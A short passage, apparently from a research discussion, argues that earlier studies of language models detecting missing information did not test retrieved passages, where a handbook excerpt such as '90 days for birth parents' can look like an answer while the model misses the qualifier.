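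Most importantly, neither study used retrieved passages. A payphone problem with no initial rate is obviously missing information, but a handbook passage can supply something that looks like the answer, such as 90 days for birth parents. Training a model to act on the gaps it notices won't help if it overlooks the word "birth" and so never notices the gap.
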